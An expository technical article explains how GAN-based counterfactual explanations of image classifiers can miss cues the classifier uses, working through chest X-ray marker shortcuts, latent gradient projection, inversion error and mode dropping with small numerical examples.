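# Classifier cues that GAN counterfactual explanations cannot show

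## How a GAN is used to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each possible label, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The rule for turning pixels into scores is fitted to labelled examples during training rather than written by hand. It is stored as numerical weights (close to seven million in one network popular for X-rays) that no one can read as a list of reasons.

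A counterfactual explanation is one way to investigate why a classifier judges an image as it does. It is an altered version of the image that the classifier judges differently, shown next to the original so that a person can look for what changed. Much of the work on such images, most of it from 2018 to 2023, makes them with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained to produce realistic pictures. The method can only show changes that the GAN can produce, and a classifier may depend on something else.

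### Cues and shortcuts

A classifier f gives an output f(x) for an image x. A cue is any property of the image that affects f(x), whether or not it is relevant to the task. For example, cloudy lungs are a cue for a pneumonia classifier if making the lungs in the image cloudier raises f(x). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the intended reason.

The standard medical example is the small metal marker that radiology technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the picture, to record left and right. Its style varies between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH).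 Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. (AUC is the chance that a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained to identify the hospital was right on 99.95% of the NIH images. Heatmaps showed that it responded strongly to the metal marker, though most other regions of the picture also indicated the hospital. The pneumonia classifier trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

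The marker was easy to detect and would have helped, but this doesn't establish whether the pneumonia classifier used it. Showing that a classifier uses a property as a cue requires changing the property and measuring the output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this with COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

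A lot of evidence about shortcuts doesn't show that changing a feature of the image changes the classifier's output. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a component of one widely used network. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, it gave the top-left corner, where hospitals print text, more than twice the average weight it gave the centre. They then switched off the same component in a version fine-tuned for diagnosis. About 5% of the predictions changed, and they changed no more often on images where the component had focused on the corner (4.9%) than on the others (5.2%). They take this to mean that other components carry the same information. That may be right, but the result is equally consistent with a classifier that detects the text and doesn't use it. The text is not a cue in the sense above until someone shows that changing it changes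 the output.

### Why not simply change the pixels?

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) ask the counterfactual question of what minimal change to an image would lead the classifier to another decision. Their example is pneumonia, where the relevant sign is clouding of the lung. A heatmap can mark the lung as important but doesn't show what about the lung mattered. A counterfactual X-ray with clearer lungs would show that the clouding mattered.

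The obvious way to find that second image is to solve for it. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, give the usual recipe, which goes back to Wachter and colleagues in 2018:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y') + \lambda \, \mathcal{R}(\tilde{x}, x)$$

Here y' is the output the user wants, the first term penalises outputs that differ from it, the second penalises changes to the original image, and λ sets the balance between them. This works reasonably well for a loan application with a dozen entries, but it fails badly for images, because a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 values and the method can change all of them at once.

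Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to a picture, chosen to maximise a network's error, makes the network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights wᵢ, then shifting every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. That total grows with the number of pixels, so changes too small to notice in any single pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

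Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples (the "adversarial" in GAN has a different meaning, explained below). Researchers are still studying them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, opens with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person but get different labels from the network.

An adversarial example satisfies the formula for a counterfactual explanation, since the decision flips and the image hardly changes, but a person who compares the two images learns nothing. Penalising large or scattered changes does not solve the problem. Goldwasser and Hooker point out that a penalty favouring few altered pixels would rule out a change of lighting, which affects every pixel but is easy to see. The search needs to be restricted to changes that leave a believable image, and a generator provides that restriction.

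### The generator and its latent codes

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks. The generator G takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training set and not from G. Training alternates between them. First D gets a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and an update makes it better at telling them apart. Then an update to G makes D more likely to err. In symbols, the two pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

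$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The inventors compared G to counterfeiters and D to the police. They proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity and D reaches its optimum at each step, the generated images end up distributed exactly like the training images, and D outputs one half for every image. They also acknowledged that real networks have limited capacity, so the proof does not guarantee this result for generators used in practice.

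In the original design, G never receives a training image. It gets only a signal, passed back through D, about how to make its output look more real. This matters for explanations because nothing in training pushes G to reproduce a detail that D does not use to tell real images from generated ones.

After training, only G is needed. The list of numbers z is the latent code of the image G(z). In StyleGAN, the family of generators used in most of this work, z has 512 numbers by default, compared with those 200,000 pixel values. Nearby codes usually give similar pictures, so a small change in z might turn a head slightly or lengthen the hair. Nobody assigns these meanings beforehand, so if there is a direction for "older" or "smiling", someone has to find it after training.

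GANs are no longer the main method of image generation. In *Image Inversion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count fewer GAN papers on their subject every year as diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, replace GANs. GANs have still improved, though. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified modern GAN that beat StyleGAN2 on face photographs. It scored 2.75 against StyleGAN2's 3.78 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better.

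Explaining a decision about a real photograph takes one more tool, because a photograph arrives without a latent code. Finding one is called inversion, and Chen and colleagues define it as a search for the code whose image comes closest to the photograph:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \mathcal{L}(G(z), x)$$

The loss compares G(z) with the photograph either pixel by pixel or by the responses the two images produce inside another network. The second comparison tracks human judgement of similarity better. One basic way to search for the code is to train an encoder E, a network that maps an image to a code in a single pass but loses some accuracy. The other is to optimise z by starting from a guess, measuring how G(z) differs from the photograph, adjusting z, and repeating. This gives closer matches but is slow. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*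 (2022) reports that one image of 1024 by 1024 pixels could take minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Hybrid methods use the encoder to make the first guess and then optimise it.

Each method produces a reconstruction, G(E(x)), that approximates the photograph x. The two may differ because the generator's range (the set of all images it can output) may not contain x.

### The search, step by step

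Given f, G and E, the basic method is only a few lines long. Goldwasser and Hooker's version is the plainest recent one. Suppose f gives the probability that a face is smiling, the photograph x scores 0.2, and the target y' is 0.75.

1. Encode the photograph: set z to E(x).
2. Compute f(G(z)), the classifier's score for the image that z currently produces. If it has passed the target, stop.
3. Otherwise move z a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, z ← z + η∇f(G(z)), where the gradient is taken with respect to z and η is the step size. Go back to step 2.
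4. Output x' = G(z) and compare it with the original.

To lower a score, the search steps in the opposite direction. It has no penalty weight λ to tune because it does not explicitly penalise distance from the original. It starts near the photograph and stops at the first image whose score passes the target.

The third step is where the generator does its work. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = G(z)}$$

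where J_G(z) is the table of how much each pixel responds to each number in the code. The right-hand factor is the same pixel gradient that produces adversarial examples. Multiplying by the table keeps the part of that gradient which matches a change the generator can make by moving z, and throws the rest away. It is also worth noticing which images the loop evaluates. They are all generated ones, beginning with the reconstruction, so once the user has set the target the photograph itself plays no further part.

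Goldwasser and Hooker applied this method to CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, using a StyleGAN3 generator and small classifiers for smiling, age, gender and attractiveness. The smile classifier was right on 91% of test images. They print six counterfactuals for it, and the change in expression is obvious in three but so slight in the rest that the viewer has to look closely. For the other classifiers, they supplemented visual inspection with a second set of models that score labelled attributes, such as lipstick or glasses, before and after the change. These scores help detect subtle changes, but only in labelled attributes. In one counterfactual, the person's hair was visibly shorter, but the scores didn't reflect this because CelebA has no label for hair length.

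Moving the search into the latent space does not abolish adversarial examples. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, ran an equally plain latent gradient search on animal faces with StyleGAN2. It flipped 92% of decisions, and yet many of the results were distorted, or had hardly changed in any way a person would call meaningful. On a score for whether the new image really lies among images of the target class, where positive is good, the plain search averaged −0.14. Their own method reached 0.74 with a similar flip rate of 95%. It measures distance using the internal responses of a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and steers away from directions that such a network would treat as brittle. (The score also relies on features of a robust network, so it probably flatters the method somewhat.)

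An invisible pattern that changes f's output is a cue by the definition above. A method built to avoid such patterns produces better-looking images, but its explanations will omit these patterns even where the classifier depends on them.

### Two families of method

Everything so far describes the first family of methods, in which the generator is trained on images alone and the classifier is brought in afterwards. These methods are convenient because one generator can be used with any number of classifiers, and a user can choose the best pretrained generator available.

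The second family of methods uses the classifier to train the generator. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) adds the classifier's output to the training objective of its system, StylEx, because a GAN trained on retinal photographs may not draw the signs of a particular disease. If it doesn't, no search through its codes can explain a classifier for that disease. Progressive exaggeration, a 2020 method by Singla and colleagues, trains a generator that takes an image and a desired shift in the classifier's output. Mertes and colleagues included the classifier for another reason. A network trained simply to turn healthy X-rays into pneumonia X-rays shows how the two classes differ in the data, but the classifier may be using only some of those differences. These methods require a new round of training for each new classifier.

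DeGrave and colleagues trained generators to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive ones and back, without using the classifiers. The generators changed the lungs, but they also added and removed markers and altered the image borders, which let people see that shortcuts were available. The classifiers reliably gave the transformed images the opposite label. DeGrave and colleagues concluded from this that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. Flipped labels can't establish that, because a decision flips once enough cues have changed, even if many others stay the same.

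Those generators could draw a marker. Others get larger features wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker show three faces whose reconstructions had a different profile, eyes or hair, and they warn that no counterfactual method will do well on an image the latent space represents badly. Suppose a generator renders the lungs faithfully but leaves blank the corner of the X-ray where the marker should be, and the classifier relies mostly on the marker and a little on the lungs. The search will still move z and may well reach its target. The resulting pair of images could then show a radiologist a change in the lungs, but not the marker that the classifier mostly uses.

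## The generator's range and three ways a cue is missed

Three numbers are enough to work through the case of the X-ray with the blank corner. Suppose an X-ray consists only of a heart size, an amount of haze in the lungs and a marker. For heart and haze, 0 is the average patient and a negative value means a smaller heart or clearer lungs. The marker is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The image to explain is x = (1, 0.5, 1), and the classifier's score for disease is

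$$f(x) = \text{heart} + \text{haze} + 4 \times \text{marker} - 3$$

Here f is a logit, a score that a fixed curve converts into a probability, with 0 corresponding to 0.5. This image scores 2.5, a probability of 0.92. Without the marker, which affects this decision more than the heart and lungs together, it would score −1.5, a probability of 0.18.

A false negative is a cue that the classifier uses but the explanation does not show. Whether the marker is a false negative depends on what the generator can draw.

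### Range, residual and classifier gap

Write R(G) for the generator's range, the images it can output. When an encoder and a generator reconstruct a photograph x, the residual r(x) is what remains after subtracting the reconstruction, and the classifier gap Δ(x) is the difference between the classifier's two outputs:

$$R(G) = \{G(z) : z \in Z\} \qquad r(x) = x - G(E(x)) \qquad \Delta(x) = f(x) - f(G(E(x)))$$

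For the usual kinds of network, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that the generator's range has zero volume among all possible images. A latent code has far fewer numbers than a picture has pixel values, but that alone doesn't prove the result, because some continuous curves (Peano curves) pass through every point of a square. The proof also relies on the generator being a chain of linear maps, shifts and simple nonlinear functions. The range of such a chain fits inside a countable collection of surfaces with no more dimensions than the latent code, and these surfaces have zero volume. Real images probably lie close to some low-dimensional surface but not exactly on it. If so, the chance that a real image falls in the range is also zero, as *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) points out.

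The generator's range has zero volume, but this proves very little. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so there are only finitely many possible files of a given size. The set of these files also has zero volume, yet it contains every photograph of that size and format that anyone will ever put through a classifier. We can conclude from zero volume that the generator misses almost every image by some amount, but not how large that amount is or whether it changes f.

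For a small residual, the classifier gap is roughly the residual multiplied, value by value, by the gradient of f and added up:

$$\Delta(x) \approx \nabla f \cdot r(x)$$

In the example, the gradient is (1, 1, 4), and the formula is exact because f is linear. A reconstruction that loses the marker has the residual (0, 0, 1) and a gap of 4. A reconstruction that gets the heart wrong by the same amount has a gap of 1. A residual in a direction that doesn't affect f produces no gap, however bad the reconstruction looks.

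A small residual can still matter. Arjovsky and Bottou trained an early type of GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked remarkably good. So a neural network could detect what the generator got wrong. The discriminator was trained to do this, whereas a pneumonia classifier's training rewards it for picking up such a detail only if the detail helps predict the label, as hospital markers do.

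Realistic images from a generator may still lack information that matters for the label, and visibly flawed ones may retain it. In *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on knee X-rays, and three radiologists could tell its images from real ones with only 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier for arthritis had an AUC of 0.89 on the X-rays, but a simple model that received only the latent codes reached 0.80. On slides of lymph node tissue, the reconstructions were visibly imperfect, yet the model using latent codes scored 0.95 against the classifier's 0.92. Both comparisons are between two different models, so they measure the classifier gap only roughly.

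### The part of the gradient that disappears

By the chain rule, the search follows the latent gradient Jᵀg, where g is the pixel gradient and J the Jacobian of G. To see what the search loses, split g into two parts. One part, g∥, is a combination of the columns of J, which are the small changes that G can make from its present image. The other part, g⊥, is at right angles to all of them. Each entry of Jᵀg is the product of g with one column of J, so g⊥ contributes zero to every entry:

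$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J^\top (g_\parallel + g_\perp) = J^\top g_\parallel$$

The size of g⊥ does not affect the latent gradient. For example, if a generator can vary heart and haze but not the marker, a pixel gradient of (1, 1, 4) gives a latent gradient of (1, 1). The search uses only 2 of the pixel gradient's squared length of 1 + 1 + 16 = 18, or 11%. If the classifier gave the marker a weight of 400 instead of 4, the latent gradient would still be (1, 1). The search would have further to go, but in the same direction.

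Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) derived the same identity in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, a study of attacks on face recognition systems. The attacker tries to find out what a particular person looks like by searching for a latent code whose image the classifier assigns to that person. Counterfactuals are found by the same kind of latent search. Their alignment score measures how much of g gets through the generator. It is the length of g∥ divided by the length of g, which in the example is the square root of 2/18, or one third. A random direction would score about √(k/d), where k is the number of latent numbers and d the number of pixel values. This baseline was 0.090 for their small generator and 0.058 for StyleGAN.

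The face classifiers' gradients scored only slightly above these baselines. A score of 0.090 squared is less than 1%, so the generators were discarding nearly all of the squared gradient. The score stayed low throughout the search while the classifier's confidence steadily rose. The search therefore succeeded using a tiny part of the gradient, and reaching the target does not show that the rest was unimportant.

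Peng and colleagues describe the rest as noise and the generator as a filter that removes it. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) go further in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, proposing that an explanation can be meaningful only if it lies along directions in which natural images vary. They split gradients for handwritten digits into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part often highlighted sensible strokes, while the remainder was a scatter of unrelated spots. Participants in a user study also judged the first part to be more structured.

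For this experiment, Bordt and colleagues needed to know the directions of variation exactly, so they trained their classifiers on images produced by an autoencoder (an encoder and a generator trained together). Some of these images were newly generated and others were reconstructions of real images. If the autoencoder failed to reproduce a small mark, the mark would also have been missing from the classifier's training images. The experiment therefore couldn't include a classifier that had learned a cue outside the generator's range, which is the case at issue here. It is good evidence that people find the discarded part of an image hard to read, but no evidence that a classifier trained on real photographs learned nothing from that part.

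As Zaher and colleagues note, authors often call the generator's range the "data manifold", as if the generator's outputs and the real images were the same set. This term makes it easy to overlook real images that the generator cannot produce. For example, a real X-ray with a marker is "off-manifold" if the generator cannot draw markers.

However, a large gradient outside the generator's range does not prove that there is a cue there. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses networks whose training data vary in only some directions. These networks still have large gradients in the remaining directions, and the gradients get larger when the data vary in fewer directions. The networks can't have learned a useful cue in the remaining directions, because the training data never varied along them.

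Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a classifier to align its gradient more closely with the directions that an autoencoder could draw. As the alignment score rose from 0.175 to 0.406, test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. Perhaps the classifier lost useful cues outside those directions, but almost any extra constraint on training can reduce accuracy. Researchers can settle this by removing a marker from a real X-ray and scoring the image again, but not from the gradient alone.

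### Erased, frozen and entangled cues

To account for these complications, this report defines a false negative more precisely as a cue that the classifier uses but the explanation does not show. A classifier *uses* a cue in an image if its output changes by more than a chosen threshold when that property alone is changed to a value found in other real images. An explanation *shows* the cue if a person comparing the displayed images could see it change and could separate its effect from that of everything else that changed. Under this definition, a pattern that occurs in no real image does not count as a cue the classifier uses, even if it would fool the classifier.

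By any sensible threshold, the classifier in the example uses the marker. The explanation can fail to show it in three ways.

**The generator erases the cue.** Let G(z) = (z₁, z₂, 0), so that no latent code produces a marker. The reconstruction of (1, 0.5, 1) is then (1, 0.5, 0), which scores −1.5, so the decision flips before the search has changed anything. If the user asked for an image that the classifier calls healthy, the algorithm that Goldwasser and Hooker use would stop at once and return the reconstruction. Comparing the result with the reconstruction would therefore show no difference. A comparison with the original photograph would show that the marker is gone, along with everything else the generator failed to reproduce, but nothing would single out the marker.

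Suppose the user notices that the reconstruction scores as healthy and asks instead what would make it look diseased. The search then raises heart and haze by 0.75 each, to (1.75, 1.25, 0), which scores exactly 0. The explanation shows a larger heart and cloudier lungs, although the classifier's original decision depended on the marker.

Generators erase much larger things than markers. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found that a generator of church scenes left out people, cars and fences, a failure known as mode dropping. Erasing one cue can also hide others, because real classifiers do more than add up separate cues. If the example's classifier counted haze only in images with a marker, through a term such as 4 × haze × marker, erasing the marker would reduce the gradient for haze to zero, and the explanation would miss the haze as well.

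**The generator freezes the cue.** In this case, G always copies the marker from the photograph and varies only heart and haze. The reconstruction is perfect, and both the residual and the classifier gap are zero. The latent gradient is (1, 1), so the search lowers heart and haze equally, by 1.25 each, until the score has fallen by 2.5. It ends at (−0.25, −0.75, 1). The explanation shows the heart shrinking from above average to below and the lungs clearing, and it attributes the decision to these two changes alone.

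The smallest sufficient change is (−0.14, −0.14, −0.56), which mostly fades the marker. The search went three times as far, a factor equal to the inverse of the alignment score of one third. This relation holds whenever the classifier and the generator are both linear and the generator responds equally strongly in every direction it can vary. A surprisingly large edit can therefore suggest that the classifier also responds to something the generator cannot change, though in practice nobody knows the length of the shortest meaningful edit.

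Attempts to improve reconstructions can cause freezing. Besides its latent code, StyleGAN has noise maps, which are grids of random values that add fine detail. *Image prediction of disease progression by style-based manifold extrapolation* (2021) fits both the code and the noise maps when inverting knee X-rays, and a radiologist gave the resulting images an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism. If a later search changes only the code, any detail stored in the noise maps stays fixed. Some designs freeze part of the image on purpose. *medXGAN* (2022) separates a patient's anatomy from the disease features that the classifier responds to, so an explanation can change the disease without changing the anatomy. This makes for clean comparisons, but a cue encoded as anatomy would stay frozen.

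**The generator entangles the cue with something else.** Suppose most training images with a marker came from a hospital with sicker patients, and the generator has learned to change the marker and haze only together. One latent number controls the heart. The other changes haze and marker by equal amounts, and some latent code reproduces the photograph exactly. The latent gradient is now (1, 5), because the second component is the sum of the weights on haze (1) and marker (4). The search reaches a score of 0 by lowering the heart value by 0.10 and the haze and marker values by 0.48 each.

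In this explanation, the marker fades to about half its original strength and the lungs clear. The marker accounts for 77% of the fall in the score and the haze for 19%, but a radiologist would have a good medical reason to attribute the fall to the clearing lungs. The generator can't show the marker's larger effect because it can't fade the marker without also clearing the lungs. The visible share of the squared gradient is 13.5/18, or 75%, so a high alignment score doesn't rule out this mistake. The missing 25% is the contrast (more marker, less haze) that would distinguish the two cues.

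This differs from a search that changes several things at once. *Explaining in Style* criticizes an earlier method, GANalyze, because its explanation of a lion-versus-cheetah classifier altered every relevant attribute together. StylEx instead changes one number at a time. That works if some number moves the marker alone, but no choice of number will separate the marker from the haze if the generator has learned them as a single thing.

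Entanglement can also cause the opposite error, a false positive, in which the explanation shows a change that does not affect the classifier's score. If the classifier gives haze zero weight and the generator stays the same, the search still clears the lungs whenever it fades the marker, and the viewer may conclude that the classifier uses haze. Changing only the haze in a real X-ray would reveal the mistake, because the score would stay the same.

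### When the image was there to be found

A poor reconstruction can also be the encoder's fault. Suppose G can draw heart, haze and marker independently, but the encoder returns a code with no marker. The reconstruction is (1, 0.5, 0), just as it was for the generator that erases markers. This is an inversion failure, because the photograph lies in the generator's range but the encoder did not find the code that produces it. Unlike the generator that erases markers, this one has a latent gradient of (1, 1, 4), so a search towards "disease" would make the marker reappear.

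| What happens to the marker | Reconstruction | Classifier gap | Visible share of squared gradient | Search towards "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator erases it | (1, 0.5, 0) | 4 | 2/18 | stops at once |
| Generator freezes it | (1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 2/18 | heart −1.25, haze −1.25 |
| Generator entangles it with haze | (1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 13.5/18 | heart −0.10, haze −0.48, marker −0.48 |
| Encoder misses it | (1, 0.5, 0) | 4 | 18/18 | stops at once |

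The classifier gap is worth measuring in an audit, but it can't detect a frozen or entangled cue, and it can't distinguish an erased cue from a bad encoder.

Researchers in compressed sensing have had to make the last of these distinctions for their own reasons. Compressed sensing is the reconstruction of an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, for instance to shorten an MRI scan. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, look for the latent code whose image best agrees with the measurements. For a common type of network and enough random measurements, they proved that with high probability the result G(ẑ) satisfies

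$$\|G(\hat z) - x\| \le 6 \min_{z} \|G(z) - x\| + 3\|\eta\| + 2\epsilon$$

where η is the noise in the measurements and ε is how far the search fell short of the best available match to them. The first term on the right is the representation error. It depends on the distance from the true image x to the nearest image in the range, so neither more measurements nor a better search can reduce it. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that it vanishes when x lies in the range.

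Experiments by Bora and colleagues show this limit. With a generator of handwritten digits, 25 measurements gave results as good as 400 did with Lasso, a standard method that uses no generator. But the generator's results stopped improving after about 100 measurements. Lasso, which can in principle output any image, overtook them after more than 500 of a possible 784. With faces, Lasso overtook the generator after more than 5,000 of a possible 12,288.

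To find out which error was responsible, they first tried to recover images that the generator itself had made. These were in the range by construction, and the search recovered them almost perfectly. Then they gave the search every pixel of real images, which removes the measurement error. An average squared error of 0.005 per pixel remained for digits and 0.020 for faces. The face pixels ran from −1 to 1, so a typical value was off by about 7% of the full scale. They concluded that representation error was the main part of the total, on the stated assumption that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones.

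Anyone making GAN counterfactuals can run the same check, without measurement error because they have the whole photograph. If inversion recovers generated images but leaves a large residual on real ones, the generator's limited range is a more likely cause than a failed search. A failed search is still possible, because the search may also be harder for images outside the range.

The parallel is limited because representation error weights every pixel equally and the classifier does not. A white marker of 20 by 20 pixels on a black background takes up 0.6% of a 256 by 256 image. Erasing it adds only 0.006 to the average squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the example it would flip the decision. For small marks like this, *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2018) offers a remedy by letting the reconstruction differ from the generator's image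 in a small number of places. If the method allows l such deviations and the latent code has k numbers, it needs on the order of k + l measurements. Such a reconstruction could keep the marker, but the search could not change the marker unless it could also alter the deviations.

### Two hard cases

A generator may be able to draw a cue but almost never do so. Suppose the example had a third latent number that changed the marker by only 0.1 per unit. Latent numbers usually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a full marker would require a value ten standard deviations from the average. Random sampling would never produce one in practice, but the image would still be in the range. The visible share of the gradient would also be 100%, because the generator's output can change in all three directions.

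The search still barely changes the marker, because the singular values of the generator's Jacobian J, which measure how strongly the generator responds in each direction, scale the steps. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026), which uses latent searches to design proteins, explains this effect. A latent step changes the image by an amount proportional to JJᵀg, where g is the pixel gradient. Because J appears twice, the marker's singular value of 0.1 is squared, giving a factor of 0.01. The pixel gradient (1, 1, 4) therefore becomes an image step in the proportions (1, 1, 0.04). By the time the score reaches 0, heart and haze have each fallen by 1.16 and the marker by 0.05.

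This is a false negative by the definition above, and rightly so, because the definition depends on what the explanation showed, not on what lay in the range. The case also blurs the line between erasing and freezing, because the same generator can come close to either, depending on how heavily inversion penalises extreme latent codes. Bora and colleagues weight this penalty at 0.1 for digits and 0.001 for faces. With such a penalty added to the squared error in the example, the reconstruction keeps 9% of the marker at the heavier weight, nearly erasing the cue, and 91% at the lighter weight, nearly freezing it.

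The other hard case is an explanation that is valid but incomplete. With the marker frozen, the search produced a patient with a smaller heart and clearer lungs, and the classifier's score fell to the threshold. Heart size and haze are cues, and changing them by that much is enough. The explanation misleads only a reader who takes it as a list of everything the classifier uses. Many people will read it that way, because they usually look at such images to find out whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

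The difficulty remains under a stricter test of causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses the traditional rule that an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. The rule fails when several causes are each sufficient. The paper is about the internal parts of neural networks, but the same problem arises with the contents of an image. A sicker patient with a heart size of 2.5, haze of 2 and a marker has a score of 5.5. Without the marker the score is 1.5, and with the marker but average heart size and haze it is 1. Both scores still mean "disease", so if we judge by whether the decision flips, neither the marker nor the patient's condition mattered. The definition therefore refers to a change in the output. Removing the marker lowers this patient's score by 4, as it did for the first patient.

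One response to incompleteness is to ask for several counterfactuals instead of one. Goldwasser and Hooker trace this idea to DiCE, a method that returns a varied set because one outcome can have many valid explanations. A varied set could well separate heart size from lung haze if it included one image in which only the heart shrinks and another in which only the lungs clear. But if the generator cannot change the marker, every image in the set will still have it.

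## Mode dropping and truncation

Whether a generator can draw a marker or a pacemaker depends mostly on its training. Adversarial training does little to prevent mode dropping, and a generator can make excellent images while omitting some kinds of content entirely. Content it has learned can also go missing when people restrict the latent codes, as they often do to get better-looking images. That restriction is easy to remove, but restoring content dropped in training usually requires new training.

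### Why leaving something out costs so little

Goodfellow pointed out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the generator's loss for an image depends only on the discriminator's output for that image. A smudged pacemaker is a fault in a single image, but a missing one is not, because most patients don't have a pacemaker. The omission shows up only as too few pacemakers across many images.

The discriminator's output does reflect wrong totals to some extent. Arjovsky and Bottou give the formula for the best possible discriminator, where P_r(x) and P_g(x) are the probabilities of an image x among real and generated images:

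$$D^*(x) = \frac{P_r(x)}{P_r(x) + P_g(x)}$$

Suppose 5% of real X-rays show a pacemaker, and a generator gets everything right except that it never draws one. Its other images are slightly too common, so D* gives them 0.487 instead of 0.5. Developers usually train G to minimise the average of −log D(G(z)), a variant of the original game. This loss is 0.693 for a perfect generator and 0.719 for the one that never draws pacemakers.

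If the generator draws pacemakers in the right share of images, but so badly that D gives those images 0.01, the loss rises to 0.889. It falls by 0.170 if the generator stops drawing pacemakers, and by only a further 0.026 if it then learns to draw them well. To learn that, the generator would probably have to draw bad pacemakers again first. If only 1% of patients had a pacemaker, leaving out all pacemakers would add only 0.005 to the loss.

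Arjovsky and Bottou proved a more general result. With the best discriminator held fixed, a training step on this cost moves the generator in the direction that reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_g \,\|\, P_r) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P_g \,\|\, P_r)$$

The first term is the average of log(P_g/P_r) over generated images. It becomes infinite if the generator makes images that could never be real, but dropping 5% of the real content raises it only to log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The second term treats both errors alike, and it has the wrong sign, so it pushes the two distributions apart. Models trained by maximum likelihood minimise the first term with P_g and P_r swapped, which becomes infinite if the model leaves out any real content. The theorem assumes that generated images have a probability density, which the same paper shows is false for the usual networks, so the theorem is better read as an explanation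 of why GANs tend to drop content than as a proof that they must.

One remedy is to let the discriminator compare several images at once. StyleGAN has a layer for this, which measures how much the images in a batch vary. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) reports that removing the layer made generated faces more realistic but less varied. So the layer helps, but a batch is a small sample. If 5% of X-rays show a pacemaker, 19% of real batches of 32 contain none. At 1%, the figure is 72%, so a generated batch without pacemakers is little evidence that the generator has dropped them.

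### Counting what is missing

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for dropped content by counting objects. They took 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and ran a segmentation network on both, which labels each pixel with one of 336 object classes. Then they compared how much area each class covered. To sum up the differences in one number, they defined the Fréchet segmentation distance:

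$$\mathrm{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here μ is the list of average areas, Σ describes how the areas vary together, and the subscripts stand for generated and training images. The more common Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses the same formula but replaces object areas with the internal responses of an image classifier, which makes it harder to trace a bad score to a specific cause.

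For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. Even StyleGAN's distance was about four times the 5.57 between two random samples of real bedrooms. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions. People were more common than fountains in the church photographs used to train a Progressive GAN, yet the GAN omitted people more. Bau and colleagues leave open why some classes disappear and others don't, though they suggest that generators skip what is hard to draw.

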